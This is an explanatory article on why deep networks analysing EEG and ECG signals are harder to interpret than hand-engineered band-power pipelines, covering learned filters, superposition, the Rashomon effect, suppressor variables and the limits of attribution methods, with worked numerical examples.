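# Why deep networks are harder to explain than hand-engineered pipelines in biomedical signal analysis

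## Biomedical signals, two ways of analysing them, and what an explanation is

Biomedical signals are recordings of how some quantity in the body changes over time. Two of the most common are the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records voltages the brain produces at the scalp, and the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records voltages the heart produces at the skin. Clinicians use them to diagnose epilepsy, sleep disorders, heart attacks and disturbances of heart rhythm, mostly by looking at the traces.

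A hand-engineered pipeline for analysing biomedical signals measures quantities that people chose and named beforehand, such as the strength of a brain rhythm or the width of a heartbeat's main spike, and passes them to a simple statistical model. A deep network instead takes the recorded voltages and learns what to measure during training. Nobody names what it measures, so its predictions are harder to explain. How much that matters depends on what someone wants explained and on how much accuracy the network adds.

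### What EEG and ECG record

An EEG channel is a voltage difference between two electrodes, usually some tens of microvolts. Much of the trace is a mixture of rhythms, which specialists sort into bands by frequency. *A revised glossary of terms most commonly used by clinical electroencephalographers* (Kane, Acharya and colleagues, 2017) lists the bands as delta (0.1 to just under 4 Hz, in practice from 0.5 Hz), theta (4 to just under 8 Hz), alpha (8 to 13 Hz), beta (14 to 30 Hz) and gamma (above 30 to 80 Hz). Large delta waves mark deep sleep, and the alpha rhythm appears over the back of the head when a relaxed person closes their eyes. The electrodes also pick up blinks, muscle contractions and the heartbeat.

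The band limits are conventions. Newson and Thiagarajan (2019), in *EEG Frequency Bands in Psychiatric Disorders*, reviewed 184 studies and found broad agreement on the limits of theta and alpha but wide variation in the other bands. They trace the bands to the 1930s and 1940s, when few other analyses were possible. *Functional analysis within latent states* argues that the standard bands do not correspond to functionally distinct kinds of brain activity. So "delta power" is an exact measurement once its limits are fixed, but its biological meaning is much less precise.

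The ECG has more clearly defined parts, because each heartbeat repeats the same sequence. *Electrocardiography* (Cascino and Shea, 2026) describes them. The P wave shows the electrical activation of the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The PR interval runs from the start of that activation to the start of activation in the lower chambers, the ventricles. It normally lasts 0.10 to 0.20 seconds; a longer interval defines first-degree atrioventricular block. The QRS complex, the tall spike, shows the activation of the ventricles. It normally lasts 0.07 to 0.10 seconds, and 0.12 seconds or more means the impulse is spreading abnormally slowly. The ST segment comes next, when the ventricles have finished activating, and normally lies close to the baseline. A heart attack can raise it, but so can inflammation around the heart, high potassium and several other conditions.

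Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles. Sleep staging means labelling each 30-second stretch, or epoch, of a night's recording as wake, REM sleep or one of three non-REM stages, N1 to N3.

### Thirty seconds through a hand-engineered pipeline

A 30-second epoch from one EEG channel, sampled 100 times per second, consists of 3,000 voltages. *DeepSleepNet* (Supratak, Dong and colleagues, 2017) used recordings from Sleep-EDF, a public sleep dataset, in this form. An example task is to decide whether an epoch belongs to N3, or deep sleep, where slow, high-amplitude delta waves are prominent.

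In the pipeline, people specify the features in advance. This is commonly called feature engineering, and Zubler and Tzovara (2023), in *Deep learning for EEG-based prognostication after cardiac arrest*, contrast it with feature learning, where an algorithm defines the features. An engineered feature here is the power in one frequency band. After a filter removes slow drift, the program estimates how the signal's power spreads over frequencies. The usual technique is Welch's method, which Vallat demonstrates in *Compute the average bandpower of an EEG signal* on a sleep recording with the same sampling rate. The method cuts the signal into short windows, computes the spectrum of each with a Fourier transform and averages the spectra. Four-second windows that overlap by half give 14 windows per epoch and a spectrum in steps of 0.25 Hz. Adding up the spectrum between a band's limits gives that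 band's power.

Setting the band limits already involves two small decisions. Gamma must end below 50 Hz, because sampling can capture only frequencies below half the sampling rate. The glossary's limits also leave a gap between 13 and 14 Hz, which the program must assign to a band. The table below includes it in beta.

The program then takes the logarithm of each power and rescales it so that the average over the training epochs is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Logistic regression, the classifier, multiplies each rescaled power x by a weight w that it learned from labelled epochs, and adds a constant b:

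score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

probability of N3 = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

With illustrative numbers, and b = −1.50, the calculation for one epoch looks like this:

| Band | Limits (Hz) | Rescaled power x | Weight w | Contribution w × x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.5 to <4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | +2.80 |
| Theta | 4 to <8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.15 |
| Alpha | 8 to 13 | −0.5 | −0.8 | +0.40 |
| Beta | >13 to 30 | −0.9 | −1.0 | +0.90 |
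| Gamma | >30 to <50 | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.20 |

The contributions add up to 4.45, the score is 2.95 and the probability is 0.95. Most of the score comes from delta power. If delta power had been average, the score would have been 0.15 and the probability 0.54, which anyone can check by hand. The five contributions and the constant make up the model's whole calculation, and each contribution has a name that a sleep specialist knows.

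### The same epoch through an end-to-end network

An end-to-end network starts from the 3,000 voltages. The first layer of the small convolutional network below comes from DeepSleepNet. It slides filters half a second long over the signal in steps of a sixteenth of a second. The full DeepSleepNet also has a parallel branch with four-second filters, which are better suited to capturing frequency, and a component that processes the sequence of epochs. But some networks need only a single epoch, such as the one-channel network in *Automated Sleep Stages Classification Using Convolutional Neural Network* (Haghayegh, Hu and colleagues, 2023).

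A convolutional layer applies filters, each a list of 50 weights. For each filter, the network multiplies the first 50 voltages by the corresponding weights, sums the products, moves 6 samples along and repeats. This gives 492 responses per filter, or 15,744 for a layer of 32 filters. Each input number has a definite meaning, such as the voltage at 12.34 seconds, but an output is identified only by its filter and position, such as filter 17 at position 203, and nobody decided what filter 17 should respond to. If a plot of its 50 weights looks like a 10 Hz wave, one can call it an alpha detector, but that name is a guess made after training, and many filters have no recognisable shape.

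**Nonlinearity.** The network replaces every negative filter response with zero, an operation called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A voltage therefore affects the score through a filter only where that filter's response is positive, and where that happens depends on the rest of the signal. This means that a voltage has no fixed weight in the score. Without nonlinear steps, the entire network would reduce to one weighted sum of the 3,000 voltages, with a single weight for each.

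**Pooling.** From every 12 neighbouring responses of a filter the network keeps the largest, which leaves 41 per filter. Exact timing goes.

A second convolution then applies 64 filters, each combining all 32 sets of responses over 8 positions. These filters can't be plotted as waveforms because their inputs are no longer voltages, and a single filter can respond to several unrelated patterns. After another ReLU, the network keeps each filter's largest response in the epoch, which gives 64 learned features.

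**Final layer.** The network multiplies each of the 64 features by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the resulting score to a probability. (To choose among all five stages, it would compute five scores and use the softmax function to convert them to probabilities that sum to one.) This step is logistic regression, as in the pipeline, so the score again splits exactly into contributions. The table would have 64 rows, and a typical row would read "feature 23: +1.7".

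The two routes use similar arithmetic. *Traumatic Brain Injury Detection Using Electrophysiological Methods* describes a second way to get band power, in which the signal passes through a band-pass filter and the power of the output is measured. Filtering is a convolution, squaring is a nonlinearity and averaging is a form of pooling. However, an engineer sets the filter's weights to isolate 8 to 13 Hz, whereas training sets the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the expert's label. Because nothing in that loss favours physiology, the filters can fit noise and artifacts, and Supratak and colleagues added a penalty on large weights in the first layer to prevent this. The network also has far more trained numbers, 18,145 in this toy example compared with 6 in the logistic regression. Humayun, Sushmit and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-end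 Sleep Staging with Raw Single Channel EEG using Deep Residual ConvNets*, used 34 layers for the same kind of input.

Researchers can apply both methods to the same data. *SLEEPNET* (2017) did so with 30-second epochs from six EEG channels. For each epoch, it gave 96 features to a logistic regression and the raw voltages, 6,000 per channel, to a convolutional network.

### What counts as an explanation

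A model is interpretable if a person can follow its own calculation in meaningful terms. The network's final layer is easy to follow, but the values it combines mean nothing to a clinician. A model can also have meaningful inputs and be too complex to follow. Zubler and Tzovara describe a study of critically ill patients in which experts scored familiar EEG patterns by eye and a random forest, a vote among 500 decision trees, predicted the outcome. Every input had a name, but nobody can follow 500 trees at once. Engineered features therefore make an interpretable model possible but don't guarantee one.

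When a model is harder to read directly, people use post-hoc explanations, in which a separate method accounts for a prediction after the model has been trained. Alqudah and Moussavi (2025), in *Bridging Signal Intelligence and Clinical Insight*, write that the coefficients of a logistic regression directly show the direction and strength of each feature's influence, while deep networks often require post-hoc techniques. They consider this a strong reason to prefer classical methods in medicine. Many post-hoc techniques are attribution methods, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction and typically display the scores as colours on the trace.

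A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Suppose the colours highlight the big slow waves of an N3 epoch. A sleep specialist will find that plausible, because a specialist would also look for slow waves. But the network may have relied on something else, such as the low level of muscle noise in a sleeper who lies still. The explanation would then be plausible but not faithful, meaning that it does not match what the network computes. A faithful explanation can just as easily look absurd, for example by pointing to a loose electrode, and this is more useful because it can reveal a real fault in the model. An expert's approval is therefore evidence only that an explanation is plausible. The table of band contributions avoids this problem because it is the calculation itself.

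Even a faithful explanation answers some questions and leaves others open. People who ask for one may want to know any of these:

- Why did this patient get this prediction?
- What does the model use in general?
- What is biologically different in the disease?

A logistic regression on band powers might be used to separate people with depression from healthy volunteers. The contribution of each band power to a patient's score explains that score. The weights, together with how the powers vary from person to person, show what the model uses in general. For a deep network, finding this out would require collecting explanations over many patients, or altering the signals systematically and observing how the scores change. Even a complete and faithful explanation showing that the model relies heavily on beta power would not establish that depression changes beta activity. Kane and colleagues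 note that alcohol, barbiturates and benzodiazepines can all produce beta rhythms, so the model may be relying on the effects of the patients' medication. Answering the biological question requires evidence about the patients, such as a comparison with unmedicated ones. A doctor with one patient mostly needs an explanation of a single prediction, while a researcher looking for mechanisms needs to understand the biology, which an explanation of the model cannot provide on its own.

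### How studies score a model

Most models output a score, and a threshold turns it into a yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Suppose three N3 epochs get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two non-N3 epochs get 0.6 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, sensitivity is 3/3 and specificity is 1/2. Raising the threshold to 0.65 lowers sensitivity to 2/3 and raises specificity to 2/2.

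The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A model with a good AUROC may still have no single threshold that suits the clinic.

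When classes differ in size, plain accuracy overrates a model that favours the common ones. The Sleep-EDF recordings that Supratak and colleagues used contain 41,950 epochs, of which 17,799 are N2 and only 2,804 are N1. A program that always answered "N2" would be right 42% of the time. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare N1 counts as much as common N2. The F1 for a class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The always-N2 program has an F1 of 0.60 for N2 and 0 for the other four stages, so its macro-F1 is 0.12.

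All of these figures depend on which data were used for training. Those 41,950 epochs came from 20 people, about 2,100 each, and epochs from one person resemble one another because the skull, the electrode placement and the person's rhythms stay much the same. If researchers pick test epochs at random, nearly every one will closely resemble epochs from the same person in the training set. A subject-wise split puts all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. Humayun and colleagues tested their network this way, which they call "patient independent validation". The choice of split matters even more in diagnosis than in sleep staging, because in diagnosis every epoch from one person usually has the same label, so a model that merely recognises the person will get the label right.

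## Why the features a deep network learns have no ready-made meaning

A network's loss function does not reward filters for measuring anything physiological. Each filter starts as random numbers. Training can lead it to measure something physiologists recognise, but only if that helps reduce prediction errors.

### How training sets a filter

*Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for brain mapping and decoding* (Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard procedure for training a network on EEG. The loss for one training example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and training adjusts all the weights together to lower the sum of these losses. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers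 the loss, and the process repeats with other examples.

One such step can be worked out by hand for a cut-down version of the sleep network with a single filter. Its feature h is the filter's largest response in the epoch, and its score is vh + b. Suppose the epoch is N3 and the network gives N3 a probability of 0.6. The gradient for the filter's k-th weight is then

(0.6 − 1) × v × xₖ

where xₖ is the voltage under that weight at the position of the largest response. With v = 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, the weight changes by +0.002 × xₖ. In other words, the filter takes on a faint copy of the half-second of signal to which it already responded most. If the epoch belongs to another stage, the sign flips and training subtracts a faint copy.

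After many steps, the filter equals its random starting values plus a weighted sum of stretches of the training signals, in which stretches that produced bigger errors count for more. If those stretches contain slow waves, the filter comes to resemble a slow wave, and if the N3 epochs in this dataset also tend to contain drift from sweating, it picks up the drift too. The formula has terms for the error, a weight and the voltage, but none that separates brain activity from sweat.

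In a deeper network, the error passes back through all the later layers before it reaches a filter, so each update to the filter also depends on the current weights in those layers. The function a filter learns therefore depends on the other filters trained alongside it.

### Band power as a special case

Reducing errors can still lead a network back to a familiar feature if that feature predicts the label well. Schirrmeister and colleagues designed a shallow network in which this could easily happen. They modelled it on filter bank common spatial patterns, a hand-engineered method for telling from the EEG which movement a person is making or imagining. That method applies fixed band-pass filters, forms weighted sums of the electrodes, takes the logarithm of the variance and passes the results to a classifier. The shallow network has the same sequence of steps, but training sets all of its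 filters and its classifier together. For one channel x and one filter w, it computes

feature = log(mean((w ∗ x)²))

where ∗ stands for convolution. If w is a band-pass filter for 8 to 13 Hz, this is log alpha power, by the same filtering, squaring and averaging as in the previous section.

The convolution theorem shows what the same formula measures with other filters. Convolution multiplies each frequency component of the signal by the filter's gain at that frequency, so, apart from effects at the edges of the recording,

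mean((w ∗ x)²) = Σ |W(f)|² P(f)

where the sum runs over frequencies f, W(f) is the filter's gain and P(f) is the signal's power. An engineer sets the gains to 1 inside a band and 0 outside it. Training can arrive at any gains that a filter of that length allows. With a gain of 1 across alpha and 0.7 across beta, the feature is the logarithm of alpha power plus about half of beta power. This is as exact a measurement as alpha power, but it has no name and nobody knows its normal range. The shallow network can hardly avoid such blends. Its filters are 25 samples long, a tenth of a second at 250 samples per second, which is too short to separate alpha cleanly from its neighbours.

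To see whether trained networks used band power, Schirrmeister and colleagues varied the strength of individual frequencies in the recordings and observed how the predictions changed. Their deep network has no built-in squaring or logarithm, yet its predictions responded most strongly to changes in the alpha, beta and gamma bands, as expected for movement. Schirrmeister, Gemein and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning with Convolutional Neural Networks for Decoding and Visualization*, applied the same method to about 3,000 clinical recordings that experts had labelled normal or pathological. Both the shallow and the deep network relied strongly on delta and theta power, "possibly alongside other features". The method changes only amplitudes, so it can't detect reliance on anything else.

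### Which known features a network can learn

Rodriguez, He and Tan (2023) looked beyond amplitude in *The potential of convolutional neural networks for identifying neural states*. They planted seven patterns in artificial signals, one at a time, and tested which ones different models could detect. Each signal lasted 20 minutes and switched about every 11 seconds between two states that differed in the planted pattern. The researchers added noise at 36 levels, from five times as strong as the signal to half as strong. They trained each model on the first 16 minutes and scored it on the last four.

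The hand-engineered pipeline computed the power in 12 frequency bands for every half-second and passed it to a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries between classes. One convolutional network received the raw voltages, and another received images showing how the power at each frequency changed over time. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.50 for guessing), averaged over the noise levels.

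| Difference between the two states | Pipeline with band powers | Network on raw voltages | Network on time-frequency images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power in the beta and gamma bands | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Sharpness of beta waves | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Waves that rise faster than they fall | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Length of beta bursts | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Gamma bursts tied to the theta cycle, same channel | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
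| Gamma bursts tied to the theta cycle, other channel | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Delay between two channels | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The raw-voltage network gained almost nothing over the pipeline when the states differed in band power. When they differed in the delay between channels, the pipeline performed at chance, because band power contains no information about timing. The time-frequency images had also lost most of that information, and the network trained on them did little better. Rodriguez and colleagues kept the version of each network that scored best on the same four minutes they used for the results. This inflates the networks' scores somewhat, but it can't explain a gap as large as 0.96 against 0.50.

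A high score shows only that a network found something that differs between the states, which may not be the planted pattern as a person would define it. For example, a sharp, triangular beta wave has extra power at odd multiples of its fundamental frequency, so a network could recognise the wave from that power without measuring its sharpness. The band-power pipeline probably also used this extra power to reach its score of 0.68.

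Rodriguez and colleagues then used recordings from electrodes in the thalamus, deep in the brain, of eight people with essential tremor who alternated between moving and resting. The pipeline scored 0.74 and the raw-voltage network 0.80. These recordings contained no planted pattern, and the researchers did not identify which features produced the gain. A larger network with access to the preceding seconds reached 0.87, but it also received the band powers, so its improvement can't be credited to learned features alone. The researchers point out that feeding a network's learned features into a support vector machine would always give equivalent results, so a feature set that closes the gap always exists, but it is difficult to find one that a person could have written down.

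Networks may also miss features that are present in the signal. *Deep learning and feature based medication classifications from EEG* (Nahmias, Civillico and Kontson, 2020) used hospital recordings to predict which anticonvulsant a patient was taking, if any. Among patients with abnormal EEGs, a deep convolutional network separated those on Keppra from those on no medication with 69% accuracy, while EEGNet, a lightweight convolutional network, reached 52%, about chance.

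### Size, depth and context

The number of learned features is an obstacle, though probably not the most serious one. The sleep network from the previous section ends with 64 features, compared with the pipeline's five, but Nahmias and colleagues worked with 570 engineered features. Nobody can keep that many in mind, yet anyone can look up the definition of one to see what it measures. Learned features have definitions too, but in the form of lists of weights.

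Depth makes those lists harder to interpret. A second-layer filter in the sleep network combines 256 first-layer responses, and nobody can plot it as a waveform. Each of its outputs depends on 6.2 seconds of signal. To describe the filter in words, one would first have to describe all 32 first-layer filters, and any vagueness in those descriptions would carry over.

The final features can be easier to name, but the names may not explain much. In their deep network for classifying movements, Schirrmeister and colleagues found that the correlation between the units' outputs and the class labels rose almost linearly from layer to layer, so the later features were closer to the answer. Someone could correctly call such a feature in a sleep network an "N3 detector" and still not know how it detects N3.

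A voltage also has no fixed weight in the network's score, because its effect depends on the surrounding voltages. The same is true of any model that measures power. Adding 20 µV to one sample raises alpha power if the sample lies on the crest of an alpha wave and lowers it if the sample lies in a trough, so no fixed weight for that sample could be right in both cases. In the study of clinical recordings, Schirrmeister and colleagues also gave the raw voltages to a linear classifier, which has only fixed weights. Its accuracy was 51.4%, compared with 84.5% for the shallow network. The nonlinear steps that deprive each voltage of a fixed meaning therefore also make the network useful. A hand-engineered pipeline needs a nonlinear step too, but that step is in one known place, the formula for power.

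### Several features in one unit

A single unit often doesn't stand for one thing, even an unfamiliar one. Researchers have found many units in image and language networks that respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network can store more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that involves several units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored this idea in very small networks.

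A small example shows how this works. Suppose two units have to keep track of three events in an EEG: a blink, an epileptic spike and a burst of chewing artifact. The network can represent them as three directions, 120 degrees apart:

| Event | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blink | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Spike | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| Chewing | −0.50 | −0.87 |

The next layer reads out an event by multiplying the two unit values by that event's row and adding the products. When a spike occurs alone, the reading is 1 for the spike and −0.5 for each of the other two events. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the next layer recovers the event perfectly. If a blink and a spike coincide, the reading for each is only 0.5. Someone who looks at unit 2 alone will see it rise with spikes and fall with chewing, and may reasonably conclude that it has no specific meaning.

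*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions for superposition: only a few features may be active at a time, and the network must be able to tolerate some interference when features are active together. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that sparser inputs led to more superposition in the toy networks. Spikes and blinks fit these conditions well because they are brief and seldom coincide. An alpha rhythm that lasts for minutes fits them less well and may be more likely to get its own direction. This is an inference from other kinds of network, and even for those, *Toy Models of Superposition* treats the exact geometry as much less certain than the existence of mixed units. Researchers try to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to separate the mixed features.

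### Different features, same accuracy

Units can be mixtures even when there are enough of them to go round, because the loss depends only on the network's output. Take an epoch with theta power θ = 6 and alpha power α = 4, and a model whose score is 2θ − α = 8. A network could have one unit for each rhythm. It could also have these two hidden units:

h₁ = α + θ = 10

h₂ = θ − α = 2

score = 0.5h₁ + 1.5h₂ = 5 + 3 = 8

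The two versions give the same output for every θ and α, so they have the same loss on any dataset. Neither h₁ nor h₂ corresponds to a single rhythm, and infinitely many other mixtures would work equally well. Accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer the version with readable units.

Nonlinearities limit this freedom but don't remove it. With a ReLU after each unit, an epoch with θ = 3 and α = 5 should still score 1, but h₂ is now 0 instead of −2, so the mixed version gives 4. Adding a third unit, h₃ = α − θ, with a weight of −1.5 in the score corrects this: 0.5 × 8 − 1.5 × 2 = 1. With this extra unit, the mixed version again matches the readable one everywhere.

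Equally accurate models can differ in their predictions for individual patients as well as in their internal workings. Breiman (2001) called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident. His simplest example was linear regression using five out of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and generally many have an error within 1% of the lowest. Each of these can give a different picture of which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

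Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models in a class whose training loss is within a chosen margin of the lowest. For a deep network, researchers can sample this set but cannot list it. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in random factors such as the starting weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, nearly all the networks had accuracies within about a percentage point of one another. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the near-best networks gave different labels. This is a strict measure, since one differing network is enough for an image to count. Apicella and colleagues also applied attribution methods to pairs of networks that made the same prediction.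 On tabular data, networks with different starting weights agreed least about which inputs mattered. Some of that disagreement could come from the attribution methods themselves, and none of the datasets contained EEG or ECG recordings.

In a suggestive case involving clinical EEG recordings, Schirrmeister and colleagues had a program search for better versions of their shallow network. The version it selected had neither the squaring nor the logarithm. Its only nonlinear step was to keep the largest of several neighbouring values, so it no longer computed the band-power formula. It scored 83.0% on the test recordings, compared with 84.5% for the original, a difference of about four recordings out of 277. Accuracy alone gives little basis for deciding which version is closer to the physiology.

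Hand-engineered pipelines have this problem too, as Breiman's regressions show. But researchers can see exactly how two rival regressions differ, for instance that one uses theta power and the other beta, whereas it is hard even to state how two networks differ. Explaining a network doesn't resolve this, because, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set of equally accurate models. That matters less to a doctor with one patient than to a researcher looking for mechanisms, since another training run might have suggested a different mechanism.

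The same effect also gives some grounds for optimism. Semenova and colleagues argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to include simple models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that noisy outcomes make the set larger, and that this is why complex models so often fail to beat simple ones on noisy problems. The argument requires that simple models can approximate the complex ones, and Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, apply it mainly to tabular data, where somebody has already chosen the variables. With raw signals, the variables still have to be chosen, and a simple model is only an option if its features contain the relevant information. In the experiment with delayed channels, there may have been many good networks, but no model restricted to band powers could have done better than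 chance.

### Why signals are harder to read than photographs

Researchers developed attribution methods largely for image recognition, where the methods partly make up for the lack of named features. If the highlighted pixels cover a dog's ear, the viewer, not the network, supplies the concept of an ear by recognising it in the picture. Highlighted samples in an EEG show when something mattered and in which channel, but a viewer often can't see what it was.

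Frequency is one reason, because a single sample has no frequency and a highlighted half-second contains delta, alpha and beta activity at once. The highlighting is the same whether the network responded to one of them, to their ratio or to the shape of the waves. Phase is even harder to see. In the experiment with delayed channels, both signals were random and their spectra had no distinguishing pattern. An attribution method could correctly highlight every sample in both channels without showing that the delay was what mattered.

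EEG features are also hard to interpret because each electrode picks up a mixture of sources from all over the brain, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same object. Schirrmeister and colleagues therefore had their networks combine all the electrodes at an early stage. They also note that irrelevant sources often affect the EEG more strongly than relevant ones. A network may therefore give an electrode a large weight only to cancel noise that it shares with another electrode. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. A viewer who sees that electrode highlighted would naturally, but mistakenly, look for the relevant brain activity beneath it.

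The ECG is closer to a photograph, because its parts have names and fixed places in the heartbeat. A cardiologist who sees a highlighted ST segment can check whether it is raised. But some ECG findings are relations between parts. In first-degree atrioventricular block, only the PR interval is abnormal. When a network detects this condition, the highlights might fall on the P wave and the QRS complex, which can both look normal.

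## Why readable features can still mislead about biology

Every step of a logistic regression on band powers is visible, but a large weight on beta power in a model that detects depression does not establish that depression changes beta power. The patients' medication may explain the weight. Beta power may also be unrelated to depression, because even a linear model with only two inputs and the best possible weights can give a large weight to an input unrelated to the disease.

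### A channel that helps without containing any signal

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two recording channels. Suppose channel 1 picks up a brain signal s, which differs between patients and healthy people, plus noise n, such as interference from the heartbeat. Channel 2 picks up only the noise, which is independent of s:

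x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

The best linear model subtracts one channel from the other and recovers the signal exactly:

ŝ = x₁ − x₂ = s

A linear model that detects a disease by subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 gives the two channels equally large weights, 1 and −1. But channel 2 is unrelated to the disease, so a model that received only channel 2 could do no better than guess. Channel 2 is a suppressor variable, useful only for cancelling the noise in channel 1.

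A suppressor can even get the larger weight. In another example from the same paper, the two groups have averages of 1.5 and −1.5 on channel 1 and identical averages on channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best score is x₁ + 2x₂. Adding 2x₂ leaves the distance between the group averages unchanged but cuts the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42, which raises the correlation with the correct label from 0.83 for channel 1 alone to 0.92.

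To find the channels that do contain the signal, Haufe and colleagues calculate how much each channel changes, on average, when the estimated signal ŝ rises by one unit. They call the result the activation pattern:

a = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

In the first example ŝ equals s, and n is independent of s, so

a₁ = Cov(s + n, s) / Var(s) = 1

a₂ = Cov(n, s) / Var(s) = 0

The weights (1, −1) specify how to combine the channels to recover the signal, while the pattern (1, 0) shows how strongly each channel contains it. Engineers who build a brain-computer interface need good weights and can ignore the pattern. A surgeon who wants to know which tissue serves a function needs the pattern, and could cut in the wrong place by relying on the weights. The weights and pattern are only guaranteed to match when the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rarely true of EEG channels.

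The sign of an engineered feature's weight may not match the disease's effect on that feature. Suppose a disease raises beta power but not gamma power, while tense muscles raise both. A good model may then give gamma power a negative weight to remove the muscles' share from beta power. Someone who sees that minus sign in the table of contributions might wrongly report that the disease lowers gamma power.

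### How often weights mislead

Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, one strong distractor 60% and other noise 30%. They trained logistic regressions to tell two classes apart and compared the weights with the true pattern of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 for a plain logistic regression, 0.65 with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights and 0.76 with a penalty on large weights. When they converted the same weights to activation patterns, the correlation rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. All the models had large weights on a region that contained only the distractor, and this was consistent across datasets. Repeating a study would therefore not expose the mistake, and the misleading weights would pass a significance test.

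Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, tested whether a linear classifier's weights show which channels carry a signal. They took recordings from 38 electrodes inside one patient's skull and added an artificial signal to some of the channels, varying its strength and the number of channels. When the signal was weak, the classifiers also gave weight to channels without it. These false positives disappeared when the signal was strong, and in most settings they seldom ranked among the ten most important channels. The researchers conclude that weights are sometimes a reliable guide to the signal, but that it is hard to know whether they are reliable for a given dataset. Scalp electrodes mix more sources than electrodes inside the skull do, so the problem is probably worse in ordinary EEG.

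### Common explanation methods have the same problem

Post-hoc explanation methods can mislead too. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated 100 datasets of 8-by-8-pixel images. The signal affected the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor the upper left and upper right. They trained linear classifiers and scored each explanation method by its AUROC, here the chance that a pixel with signal gets more importance than a pixel without. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, stayed near 0.6 even when the classifier was almost perfect. So did permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the predictions worsen. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, did moderately well. Activation patterns and closely related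 methods approached 1. Some methods gave the corner with only the distractor more importance than the corner with only the signal.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas that explain such results. Their reasoning is easy to apply to the model ŝ = x₁ − x₂. The table assumes that s and n have means of 0 and variances of 1 and 9. The person has s = 1 and n = 2, so the channel values are 3 and 2 and the score is 1.

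| Method | Channel 1 | Channel 2 (noise only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or weight | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP: share of this person's score | +3 | −2 |
| Permutation: increase in squared error | 20 | 18 |
| Counterfactual: smallest change that brings the score to 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

Only the activation pattern assigns channel 2 a value of zero, because it accounts for how the channels vary together in the data. The gradient depends only on the model, and shuffling a channel creates combinations of values that never occur in reality.

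Both studies used linear models and simple artificial data, and Haufe is a co-author of both. Wilming and colleagues say that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors matter in practice, and that this may differ considerably between fields. They recommend simulations with realistic data for each application, and other researchers have since run such tests with simulated EEG.

### Whether an explanation should show a suppressor

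Still, an explanation that left out channel 2 would not be faithful to the model, because the model uses that channel. If the channel's electrode comes loose and reads zero, the score of the person in the table jumps from 1 to 3. Without channel 2 in the explanation, whoever maintains the system would have no reason to check the electrode.

Haufe's group accepts part of this. Wilming and colleagues grant that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging, and Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, add that developers may want a list of every feature a model uses so they can drop the rest. They object to what people conclude from the list. A reader who sees importance on channel 2, the heartbeat channel, will probably think, wrongly, that the score depends on the heartbeat. The model uses that channel to make its score independent of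 the heartbeat. When the heartbeat interference grows, x₁ and x₂ rise together and the score stays the same.

A blood marker for a disease may have different normal levels in men and women, even when the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who learns that sex was important to the model may wrongly infer that it affects the risk of disease, or may decide that the model is faulty because sex has nothing to do with the disease.

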